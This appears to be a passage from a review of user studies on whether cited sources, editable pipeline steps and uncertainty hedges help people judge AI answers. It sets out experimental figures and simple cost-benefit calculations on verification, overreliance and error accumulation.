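People click cited sources more when they have come to read. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 37,561 people who searched the Washington Post's website in autumn 2024. Some saw the usual results below an AI answer that cited up to five Post articles, and the rest saw only the results. With AI answers, the share of searches followed by a click on a cited article was 14 percentage points higher. That is much more than Google's 1%, but readers may have clicked to get the full story rather than to check the AI answer.

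People may not check sources even when asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to use nine chat systems and assess whether the answers were right, but didn't mention the references. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%. Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most systems, including some with poor references.

People opened sources at a far higher rate in *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026). Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict and two boxes that opened the underlying documents in the same window. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants were paid to judge the AI's verdicts, so the convenient layout was only one reason to open the documents.

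People's accounts of their habits suggest more checking than the browsing data does. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, their October 2026 study of factuality indicators. Of these, 947 said they sometimes verified answers, 14 said they always did and 39 said they never did. Reviewing the AI's sources was among their most common methods. The survey and the browsing data can both be right, because someone who opens one source in a hundred can truthfully say they sometimes check.

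### When checking is worth the effort

Leaving a source unopened can be a sensible choice. In a simple cost-benefit account, a check is worthwhile when:

believed chance of error × loss from the error × chance of detecting it > cost of checking

Suppose the pharmacist thinks a summary has a 10% chance of containing an error. An error would add 30 minutes of work later, and a check would catch it 80% of the time. Checking is then worth 0.10 × 30 × 0.80 = 2.4 minutes. If the citations lead her to believe the chance of error is 2%, the value falls to 0.48 minutes, and a check that takes half a minute no longer seems worthwhile.

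| Situation | Believed chance of error | Value of checking (minutes) | Cost (minutes) | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citations | 10% | 2.4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Citations reassure her | 2% | 0.48 | 0.5 | No |
| Citations reassure her, but each opens the exact passage | 2% | 0.48 | 0.1 | Yes |
| She has to search a long report | 10% | 2.4 | 5 | No |

If the real chance of error is still 10%, she loses an average of 1.9 minutes per summary by deciding not to check in the second row. The citations made checking possible, but they also raised her trust enough that she chose not to do it. However, the fall from 10% to 2% in her estimate of the chance of error is invented, and citations had only small effects on trust in Li and Aral's experiment. The third row shows that making checking easier can offset greater trust.

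The account also explains why a 1% click rate on Google may be reasonable. If a wrong answer about a film's running time would waste one minute, a 10% chance of error justifies at most six seconds of checking, even if the check always works.

Some behaviour fits this account. In *Show me the evidence*, 83% of participants who saw only a verdict and a certainty score opened all the documents. Among those who also received a written explanation, the figure was 55% for one kind of explanation and 57% for the other. An explanation gives people part of what they would learn from the documents, so they gain less by opening them. People who trusted the system more also reported using the evidence less (a correlation of −.29), which fits the account if they expected fewer errors. In interviews for the October 2026 study, people said they would use a chatbot's stated confidence to decide how much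 to check.

But the chance of detecting an error is hard to know in advance, and a reader who overestimates it will spend time on useless checks. The formula also leaves out how checking affects readers' decisions about right answers. Checking can reassure a reader who was about to reject a right answer, but a reader who misreads the source may reject one they would have accepted.

### Sources and explanations with right and wrong answers

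*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how sources affect people's decisions. In the study, 308 American participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. For each question, they saw one reply from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, though participants didn't know this. The replies came with or without an explanation of up to 180 words, and with or without links to three sources.

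Kim and colleagues randomly matched questions to types of reply. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last row is the first row minus the second.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discrimination (percentage points) | −11.0 | −4.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |

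Discrimination is negative in two columns because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the correct ones. The differences between columns are more informative than the individual values.

Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Adding sources to an answer with no explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and these two effects differed significantly (p = .002). When the answer had an explanation, adding sources widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers by about 8 points instead of 16.

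The display that best helps people tell right answers from wrong ones doesn't always leave them with the most right answers. If people kept accepting answers at the rates in the table, showing sources alone would lead to more right answers than showing sources with an explanation only if the system was right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, the extra right answers people accept because of the explanation would outnumber the extra wrong ones. But people might accept answers at different rates if the system were more accurate.

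Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their own final answers to these questions from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. An interface can therefore reduce overreliance while making people who are still misled more confident.

Participants accepted 63% of Theta's wrong answers when they opened a source, compared with 76% when they left the sources closed. They accepted 82% of its right answers after opening a source and 75% otherwise. Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source, and people opened at least one for only 26% of the replies that had them.

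These gaps may partly reflect who chose to check, since careful people may both open sources and reason better. The same caveat applies to Ding and colleagues' finding of lower trust in checked answers.

Opening sources probably doesn't explain the whole benefit of showing them. People opened a source for only a quarter of the wrong answers that came with sources, yet showing sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 points on average. If clicks alone caused that drop, the people who clicked would otherwise have accepted about 95% of the wrong answers, which seems unlikely. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may also encourage slower thinking. But people who didn't click spent hardly any longer on a reply than people who saw no sources, so chance may also explain some of the drop.

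The same figures give a rough test of the 80% detection rate in the pharmacist's example. Even if checking caused the whole 13-point gap on wrong answers, that increase in the chance of catching an error would be worth only about 0.4 minutes to her, while participants who opened sources spent about one minute longer. Those participants also accepted right answers more often, which adds to the value of checking, but the chance of catching an error was still low.

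It was low even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links to bad pages, such as the one about the invented hot-dog champion, would help even less.

### Why lower trust did not lead to more editing

*PaperTrail* splits a chatbot's answer and the source papers into separate claims, then matches them. Readers can see which of the answer's claims have support, and red cards list relevant claims that appear in the papers but not in the answer. The comparison interface also offered more than ordinary links, since it highlighted sentences in the answer and displayed the source text for each.

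The 26 participants were researchers and engineers at NASA. Their one task with each interface was to improve a draft of about 300 words that a language model had written about research on Mars exploration. After each task they rated their trust in the model and their confidence in the edited text. To measure reliance, the study compared the words in the original and final drafts, with 1 for no changes and lower scores for more rewriting.

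| | Comparison interface | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | .525 |

Trust fell moderately, by 0.44 standard deviations, while reliance and confidence did not change significantly. The paper proposes three explanations, and its other data allow a partial test of each.

One possible explanation for why PaperTrail made no difference is that learning the new interface took attention away from editing. This has some support, mainly from the usability ratings and comments. Participants rated PaperTrail as less usable (4.48 against 5.05, p = .026), and some found it cluttered or slow. It took about 90 seconds on average to process a new question. However, participants reported almost exactly the same mental workload with both interfaces. More than half also blamed the time limit, and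 one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." But the limit was the same for both interfaces, so it better explains why people edited little in general than why PaperTrail made no difference.

Another possibility is that participants distrusted the model but trusted PaperTrail to warn them about its mistakes. The trust questionnaire covered only the model, so the study can't test this directly. If many people had relied on the interface this way, those who found it more usable might have edited less. But usability and reliance were only weakly correlated (.16), which is slight evidence against the idea.

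The paper also suggests that PaperTrail may have raised trust for some people and lowered it for others, so the changes in their editing cancelled out. With the comparison interface, people who trusted the model more also edited less (a correlation of .57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was close to zero (.06). This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the difference comes from a table of dozens of correlations among 26 people. Trust ratings were also no more spread out with PaperTrail than without it. A better test would compare each person's change in trust with their change in editing, which the paper doesn't report.

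A simpler explanation is that PaperTrail marked claims in the chatbot's answers, while the study measured changes to a separate draft that was already in the editor. To correct the draft, even a participant who doubted the chatbot had to ask about the right topic, notice a problem in the answer and then find the corresponding sentence in the draft.

The result is also weak evidence of whether people caught errors, because nobody judged whether the edits improved the text. Someone who corrected only one crucial number would be scored as highly reliant, while someone who rewrote accurate sentences would not. And with 26 people, the study was likely to detect a difference in reliance only if it was larger than about 0.57 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller but useful effect.

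### Which source displays help

Making sources easy to check is the best-supported way to get people to look at them. In *Show me the evidence*, participants accepted 73% of the right AI verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a discrimination of 38 points. That is far higher than any result in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but every participant had the documents, so there is no way to tell how much the documents contributed. The tasks also differed, because participants in *Show me the evidence* could choose to "do more research" instead of committing to an answer, and the researchers had not selected claims that most people get wrong.

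Opening more documents doesn't always help, either. Participants without a written explanation opened the most documents, but they distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as the other two groups (37 points, against 37 and 39). The other participants probably learned enough about the documents from the explanations to make up for the reading they skipped.

A link to the exact passage reduces effort further and makes an unsupported claim easier to spot. Readers can compare a short passage with the statement directly, but on a whole page they can't easily tell whether the support is missing or just further down. In the interviews for the October 2026 study, people preferred such excerpts, and one liked that "it's saying exactly which part was taken from the source". This is evidence only of preference. *PaperTrail* can't show whether passages help people catch more wrong answers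 than page links do, because both of its interfaces showed source text, and none of these experiments compared the two while keeping everything else the same.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that visible mismatches help people reject wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones (p = .002). Because only three explanations were contradictory, differences between the questions could account for part of the gap. Still, 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources.

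Most people missed the contradiction even when it was in front of them, so an interface may need to point it out. Omissions caused most of the accuracy loss in Agnoli and colleagues' audit of health answers, so an interface could also show what an answer leaves out, as PaperTrail's red cards do. But automatic warnings can be wrong. For example, PaperTrail may flag a claim as unsupported only because the evidence is missing from its collection of papers.

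Catching a wrong answer depends on the reader knowing enough to recognise a problem. The main experiment in Warren and colleagues' October 2026 study shows how little people may notice without help. Each of its 5,151 participants saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or medication. The wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and the wrong gardening answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and of wrong ones at 3.63. They couldn't open sources from a screenshot, so source icons couldn't help them find the errors.

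The participants did care about accuracy. Among those who had seen a display of the chatbot's confidence, trust fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale when they learned that the answer was wrong. But they might not have found the error even with access to a source. *Show me the evidence* hid where its documents came from, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability. A patient who opens a passage about a drug may see the right name and a precise number and take the answer as confirmed, without noticing, as a pharmacist might, that the dose is for infants.

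## Do fixed steps improve results or only raise confidence?

A cited source helps only readers who can recognise a mistake. Fixed steps give those readers more chances to find one, because they show the work between the question and the answer. In experiments so far, people often felt more in control when they could see and change the steps, but their results were rarely more correct.

### How a pipeline divides the work

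A pipeline splits a request into smaller tasks and passes the result of each one to the next. The pharmacist's tool has five steps, from search terms to summary, and she can inspect the results of the first four before the tool writes the summary. If the table of trials gives a dose of 50 mg where the paper gives 5 mg, she only has to correct one cell. In chat, she would have to find the mistake in finished prose, describe it in a new message and check that the model had changed nothing else.

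Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, built two tools, Stepwise and Phasewise, that use fixed steps to help people analyse data with code. In Stepwise, the model proposes one small goal at a time and lists its assumptions about the data as editable text. When the user approves them, the model writes code for that goal, the tool runs it, and the model proposes the next goal. Phasewise takes the whole task through three phases: assumptions about each relevant column, then a plan, then the code.

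In both tools, changing an early step makes the model redo everything after it. This keeps the steps consistent but discards any corrections the user has made to later steps. Some participants avoided editing early steps for that reason, and one discovered the loss only afterwards.

Only Phasewise has strictly fixed steps. In Stepwise and several other tested systems, the model chooses new goals for each task, so the experiments provide better evidence about visible, editable steps than about sequences designed in advance. A company can measure how often each step of a fixed sequence fails and improve the weakest one, which is harder when the steps change with every request.

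A step shown on the screen may also differ from what the program does. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' tools, the model sometimes appeared to write code that did not reflect an assumption the user had edited. As with an unfaithful citation, the user sees a reason that did not produce the result.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose that each of the pharmacist's five steps is right 95% of the time, and that an error in one step doesn't make errors in the others more or less likely. The chance that all five are right is

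0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so nearly one summary in four contains an error. If she catches and fixes half of the errors in each step, every step becomes 97.5% reliable, and the chance that all five are right rises to 0.975⁵, or about 88%.

Errors may not be independent in practice. If the same difficult questions cause every step to fail, as many as 95% of the summaries could be error-free. If no summary contains more than one error, 75% are error-free.

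Chat has only one visible step, but the model still has to find the right trials and read the doses correctly. The multiplication therefore does not mean that chat is safer, and the user can't see where the model went wrong.

Checking every step is not necessarily better than checking only the final result. Suppose the pharmacist ignores the steps but catches and fixes half of the faulty summaries. The share of correct summaries is then 77% plus half of the remaining 23%, or about 89%, slightly better than the 88% she would get by checking each step. Intermediate results therefore improve the outcome only if they help her catch a larger share of the errors. That seems likely for a wrong dose, which is easier to spot in a table than in a paragraph, but only an experiment can show whether people catch more.

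People can also "correct" something that was already right. Let *p* be the reliability of a step, *c* the share of its errors that the user fixes and *d* the share of right results that the user spoils. Then:

reliability after review = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Review helps only if *d*, the share of right results the user spoils, is smaller than *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *c* is the share of errors the user fixes and *p* is the reliability of each step. With 95% reliable steps and a user who fixes half of the errors, the limit is 2.6%, or about one right result in 38. If the pharmacist spoils 3%, her chance of a correct summary falls to 76%, slightly lower than without review. With 99% reliable steps, the limit drops to 0.5%. As models improve, reviewers therefore have to be more careful for review to help.

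### The first step-by-step interfaces

*AI Chains* (2022) was an early system of this kind. It defined a set of basic operations for language models and linked them into workflows that users could control, according to He and colleagues' fact-checking study.

A year later, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, tested a way to show spreadsheet users what a model had done without making them read code. The user types a request, a model turns it into code, and the program translates the code back into short numbered instructions that the user can edit and resubmit. They called the method grounded abstraction matching, where "grounded" means that the instructions correspond to the code the program ran, not to a document.

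One participant asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won. The program's first instruction selected rows where the host city was New Orleans, so it counted Super Bowls played there. The participant could not have known this from the number alone. They changed the instruction to select games won by the city's team, the New Orleans Saints.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with a version that relied on general advice on phrasing requests. Twelve people used each version. According to the paper, the instructions helped people recover from failures and gave them more confidence and a greater sense of control. But all 24 participants completed all the tasks, so the instructions could not have raised the success rate. The two groups also did not differ clearly in time, number of attempts, workload or usability ratings.

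*Beyond ChatBots* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to planning. Its system, ExploreLLM, splits a request such as a trip to Tokyo into cards for flights, accommodation, travel documents and so on. Users tick options on each card, and the system uses their choices in later suggestions. Eight people compared it with ChatGPT and found that the structure helped them think and made it easier to adapt the answers to their preferences. These findings concern usefulness rather than accuracy, since a travel plan can suit someone's preferences and still include a museum that has closed.

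### Do people catch more mistakes when they can see the steps?

Kazemitabaar and colleagues came closer to an answer by giving people tasks that the model could not do alone. They compared Stepwise and Phasewise with a chat tool. All three ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The 18 participants regularly analysed data and knew how to program. Each completed two tasks with every tool.

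The researchers adapted six questions about real datasets and made some of the data messier until every tool failed every task in ten test runs. One question was which five Nivea products were most highly rated. The model missed the company's sub-brands and failed to extract the numbers from the ratings column. Each task contained two such problems, and participants knew they had to find them. If they said they had finished while a problem remained, the experimenter gave them a hint.

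| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Hints needed | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks not completed within 15 minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Neither the number of hints (p = .606) nor completion time differed significantly between the tools. Participants felt about equally successful with all three, but they felt more in control with Stepwise (p = .001) and Phasewise (p = .004) than with chat. They also found it easier to intervene when the model went wrong and to verify the result.

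The eight hints with Stepwise are 38% fewer than the 13 with chat, which would be a valuable reduction if it were real. With 18 people, the study could easily have missed a benefit of that size. More tasks went unfinished with Stepwise (four) than with chat (one), but those numbers are too small to compare. The experiment doesn't settle whether steps help people find errors, but it does show that people can find verification clearly easier without clearly catching more errors.

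The sense of control may not have come from the steps alone. Stepwise and Phasewise also let people edit the code and ask side questions about the data, which the chat tool did not. Participants ran 82 side queries, mostly to understand the data, and several complained that they couldn't edit the code in chat. A designer could add both features to a chat window without dividing the task into steps.

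The interviews suggest that steps can both encourage and discourage checking. One participant noticed in a data summary that some Korean dramas had the genre "Unknown" and immediately changed the related assumption. Another said that when the assumptions were not editable, they tended to "just go with it as opposed to being critical." But a third felt less need to validate the result after inspecting each step. That is risky if the inspection misses errors, because steps that each look right can still produce a wrong answer. Phasewise also overwhelmed people with information more than chat did (p = .008).

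The model failed every task at first, so participants had few chances to damage a correct result. The experiment could measure how much human review helped, but hardly any of the harm it might cause.

### When people edit a plan that is already right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) included correct plans as well as flawed ones. The study's 248 participants worked with an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with other software. The GPT-3.5 agent wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into an action in a simulated service, such as booking a flight. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or change each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

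The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5. The agent's original plans were flawed in three tasks and perfect in the other three. The table's fourth column gives the share of people in the fully automatic group who trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome.

| Task | Original plan score | Score after editing | Trusted the plan | Right result, fully automatic | Right result, user involved in both stages |
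|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 81% | 6% | 22% |

Editing improved the currency plan but made all three perfect plans worse. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times, and split them 126 times. A perfect score required every necessary detail, so some deletions probably removed information the agent needed.

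The gains and losses from user involvement nearly cancelled out. Averaged over the six tasks, the agent reached the right result 54% of the time without user involvement and 56% when people could change both the plan and the actions, which was not a reliable difference. The rate was 47% when people could change only the plan and 53% when they could change only the actions. Reviewing actions clearly helped with the trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who could change only the actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

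Participants did not notice which plans were flawed. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, people trusted both the perfect and the flawed plans 87% of the time on average. He et al. suggest that the plans looked convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of the request. One participant wrote that they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

However, some of that trust was more reasonable than it appears from the plan scores. The question was whether carrying out the plan could lead to a correct outcome, and the flawed credit card plan did so 78% of the time. The study still counted trust in that plan as a misjudgment. It counted trust in the plan for Japan as correct, even though that plan nearly always led to a wrong result. Trust was most clearly misplaced in the currency plan, which 89% of people trusted even though it never worked without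 editing.

Letting people edit the plan or change the actions made no significant difference to how much they said they trusted the agent. One possible reason is that they got no feedback on whether their changes had helped. Another is that a general trust questionnaire can miss doubts about a particular plan.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current agent would probably handle an alarm or a currency exchange without help. People would then have fewer errors to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse.

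### When the format causes the error

The currency plan failed because the plan format allowed the agent only one action per main step. The request involved two exchanges, and the model put both into one main step, so the agent carried out one and skipped the other. The plan would have made sense to a human assistant, which may be why so few participants fixed it, even though a tutorial had explained the rule.

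Failures also occurred when the plan was perfect. In 717 such cases, He and colleagues found 235 wrong results, about a third. In 48.5% of the failures, the model did not produce a valid action at some step, for example because it left out a required value. In another 48.9%, the action was valid but contained a wrong value, and in the rest the model chose the wrong action.

Software can detect an invalid action because the action doesn't fit the required format, but a wrong value can still fit it. If the pharmacist's table has an empty cell in the dose column, the tool can stop and prompt her to check it, but a format check won't catch a dose of 50 mg when the paper gives 5 mg.

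A required format might also change how accurate the model is. A dose column could prompt it to look for a number it would otherwise have left out, or to invent one when the paper gives none. While writing their templates, Kazemitabaar and colleagues informally observed that the model stuck too closely to sample answers, so they specified the format and almost none of the content. Neither they nor He and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without a required format, so the failures show that a format can cause errors, but not whether it causes more than it prevents.

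### Steps in fact-checking

The fact-checking system by He and colleagues, described earlier, allows a more precise test because every claim was either true or false. In their experiment, 233 people judged ten claims, saw the AI's verdict on each and could then change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the claims. To reach each verdict, it split the claim into three smaller ones and checked them separately. For a claim about a trade agreement, it checked whether the agreement is a treaty, whether it extends the trading system to services, and whether all members of the World Trade Organization belong to it.

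All four groups had the same documents. The control group judged each claim as a whole and saw only the AI's final verdict. A second group also saw the AI's steps and its answer to each one. A third group worked through the same steps themselves before they saw the AI's answers. A fourth group did the same and also rated how useful each document was.

The accuracy figures in the first row come from the paper. The other rows follow from its results for each claim, since anyone who answers a true-or-false question correctly has either accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice.

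| | Claim judged whole | AI's steps shown | Steps worked through | Steps worked through, documents rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 71% | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Right advice accepted | 86.5% | 85.7% | 79.7% | 74.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 66.0% | 75.6% | 65.6% | 67.8% |
| Discrimination (percentage points) | 20.5 | 10.1 | 14.1 | 6.6 |

The people who judged each claim as a whole had the highest accuracy and the best discrimination. They were also the only group to do even slightly better than the AI alone, which was right 70% of the time.

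Showing the AI's steps increased overreliance. When the AI's verdict was wrong, people who had first given the right answer kept it 73% of the time if they saw only the verdict, but 47% of the time if they also saw the steps. All three wrong verdicts included at least one wrong step, which the second group could see. Most of them still accepted the verdict, perhaps because the steps made it look well reasoned.

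He and colleagues conclude that working through the steps can help when the AI's advice is misleading. People who did so were more accurate than the control group on two of the three misleading claims (26% versus 9%, and 63% versus 59%) but less accurate on the third (15% versus 33%). Averaged over the three, both groups got about 34% right, while people who only saw the AI's steps got 24% right. Working through the steps therefore seems to have prevented the harm caused by displaying them, but it also made people reject more correct advice.

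In the last two groups, the half who judged the individual steps more accurately scored 70% overall, and the other half scored 58%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the method works when people consider the steps carefully enough. A simpler explanation is that people who are good at checking small claims are also good at checking larger ones. Even the more accurate half scored no higher than the average for people who had judged each claim as a whole.

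Asking people to rate the documents increased mental demand and lowered accuracy, although it was meant to make them read more carefully. The pharmacist might cope better, since she knows the subject and has more at stake than a paid participant, but the result is still a reason not to add compulsory checks to every step.

### Chat compared with a dashboard

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè and colleagues gave 134 industrial decision-makers three tasks of increasing difficulty. About half used a GPT-4o chatbot and the rest used a dashboard with the same simulated factory data. Accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 1.

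| | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all tasks | 0.756 | 0.730 |
| Accuracy, easiest task | 0.933 | 0.857 |
| Accuracy, middle task | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Accuracy, hardest task | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Time, easiest task (seconds) | 81 | 118 |
| Time, hardest task (seconds) | 380 | 339 |

Overall accuracy did not differ clearly between the chatbot and the dashboard (p = .188). Chatbot users were more accurate on the easiest task, but this lead had disappeared by the hardest one. That change was significant (p = .029), although the dashboard's small lead on the hardest task was not. The chatbot also reduced mental workload, but less so on the harder tasks. Its advantage may have shrunk because chat users have to remember figures or scroll back to compare them, while a dashboard keeps several in view. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so dashboard users may have caught up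 as they learned to use it. The harder tasks also had more than one defensible answer, so the scores partly reflect how the researchers chose to mark them.

Chatbot and dashboard users were about equally willing to base a decision on their interface's output alone (p = .438). In Figliè and colleagues' earlier interviews, by contrast, nearly everyone chose the dashboard for situations that called for confidence. Participants in the new experiment each used only one interface, so they weren't directly comparing the two. When the question allowed them to verify the output with another analytical tool first, chatbot users were more willing to rely on it than dashboard users (p = .009).

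A dashboard is an imperfect stand-in for a pipeline because it doesn't generate an answer. Users choose which charts to open, in any order, and do the reasoning themselves. Any error in the final decision is their own, while a pipeline's users have to notice errors a model made. The chatbot also had some features of a pipeline, since it got its data through a limited set of predefined functions. The experiment compared people who read the data themselves with people who had a model retrieve and explain it, and neither group could inspect a sequence of generated steps.

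None of these experiments separates the effect of dividing a task into steps from the effect of letting people review those steps. A direct test would give the same model the same requests through free-form chat, through a pipeline with hidden steps, and through the same pipeline with visible, editable steps. Comparing the first two would show whether dividing the task improves the model's output, and comparing the last two would show whether people add anything by reviewing the steps.

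### Why control can feel like accuracy

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its results, even slightly (cited in He et al.). That willingness makes sense if people can recognise which results need changing. If they can't, being able to edit the output reassures them just as much but doesn't prevent errors.

Participants in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study described this reassurance. One felt "more confident" with Stepwise because they could manipulate the steps naturally. Another was not afraid to edit a step that was only a couple of lines long. The researchers caution that these comments describe perceived control, and that future work should measure actual control.

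More involvement doesn't always raise confidence. In the plan-then-execute study, people who could edit the plan were less confident in it than people in the fully automatic group, and people who could change the actions were less confident in how the agent had carried them out. Involvement also increased their workload.

The two studies may have had different results because they used different comparisons. In the study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, participants had to find and fix the model's mistakes with every tool, so editable steps made that work more manageable. The study by He and colleagues compared user involvement with full automation, in which people had nothing to fix. People who have to decide whether a step belongs in the plan may notice problems they would not consider if they were only watching.

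That lower confidence didn't make people better judges of the plans, though it could have been useful, since roughly half of the agent's results were wrong in every group. People's decisions to trust or distrust a plan matched its quality about 50% of the time, whether or not they could edit it.

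## Can signals of uncertainty bring trust closer to accuracy?

People trusted flawed plans as often as perfect ones in He and colleagues' plan-then-execute study, and nothing on the screen marked the flawed ones. An interface could warn users about the outputs most likely to be wrong. The warning can be a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but..."), a highlight on a doubtful passage, or a number such as "70% confident". Unintended cues can also warn users, as contradictory explanations did in the 2025 experiment on sources. Li and Aral's coloured highlights lowered trust in AI answers, but lower trust is an improvement only if it mainly affects wrong answers.

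### Warnings have to track errors

Suppose the pharmacist reads 100 summaries, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without warnings, she accepts 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. A warning lowers her chance of accepting a summary by 40 percentage points. When she rejects a summary, she does the work herself and gets it right 60% of the time.

| | No warnings | Warning on every summary | Warning on 15 wrong and 8 right summaries |
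|---|---|---|---|
| Right summaries accepted | 90% | 50% | 86% |
| Wrong summaries accepted | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Overall acceptance | 88% | 48% | 79% |
| Discrimination (percentage points) | 10 | 10 | 36 |
| Final correct results | 79 | 71 | 82 |

Warning her about everything makes her far more suspicious but no better at telling right from wrong, and she ends up with fewer correct results. The gain in discrimination is

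effect of a warning × (share of wrong answers with a warning − share of right answers with a warning)

which for the last column is 40 × (0.75 − 0.10) = 26 points. If every summary has a warning, both shares are 1 and the gain is zero. The gain is also zero on average if the warnings appear at random.

A system's stated confidence, like a user's trust, can be calibrated on average without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, as Yona, Geva and Matias point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026).

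The formula leaves out one way a badly placed warning could help. If the warning prompts the pharmacist to look something up, she may be able to tell right answers from wrong ones using what she finds, even though the warning didn't distinguish them.

### Hedges placed at random

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges that were unrelated to whether an answer was correct. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. In two of the groups, a randomly chosen half of the AI's answers began with a hedge.

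| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with general hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Gave the correct answer | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. General hedges had smaller, non-significant effects in the same directions. Participants who saw first-person hedges more often attributed them to the system's limits, while those who saw general hedges more often attributed them to a hard question or conflicting evidence.

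First-person hedges reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. People accepted 67% of the AI's wrong answers when it never hedged. People who saw first-person hedges accepted 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge and 48% of those that had one. People without the AI gave the same wrong answers 35% of the time, and they worked faster than people who had the AI without hedges.

Because the hedges were placed at random, they could have helped only by changing how people treated the answers. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet on 34% of the answers with hedges and 23% of those without. But their overall accuracy was about the same on both (76% and 74%), so the hedges may have worked partly by making people warier of the system in general.

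The system's low accuracy also made hedging more likely to help. In the first-person group, hedges lowered people's accuracy by about 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when it was wrong. At those rates, hedges placed at random improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. For general hedges, the limit is about 57%. With a more accurate system, hedges would have to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones to help.

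### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The probabilities that a language model assigns to possible answers contain some information about which of its answers are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues tested how much of that information reaches readers. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

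The three models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The models' ordinary explanations gave readers little sign of which answers were right. Participants who read them had AUCs of only about 0.59 to 0.60 and, on the multiple-choice questions, mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers but no better at telling which were correct. Across the models, people trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones (medians of 115 and 34 words for GPT-3.5), and they trusted bare statements such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]" least. Their AUC, which measures how well their confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

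Steyvers and colleagues tested whether better wording would help by having the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, and showing people a mixture. They then kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. These ratings were closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings of the ordinary explanations did. This is a simulation, since nobody used a system whose wording always matched its confidence.

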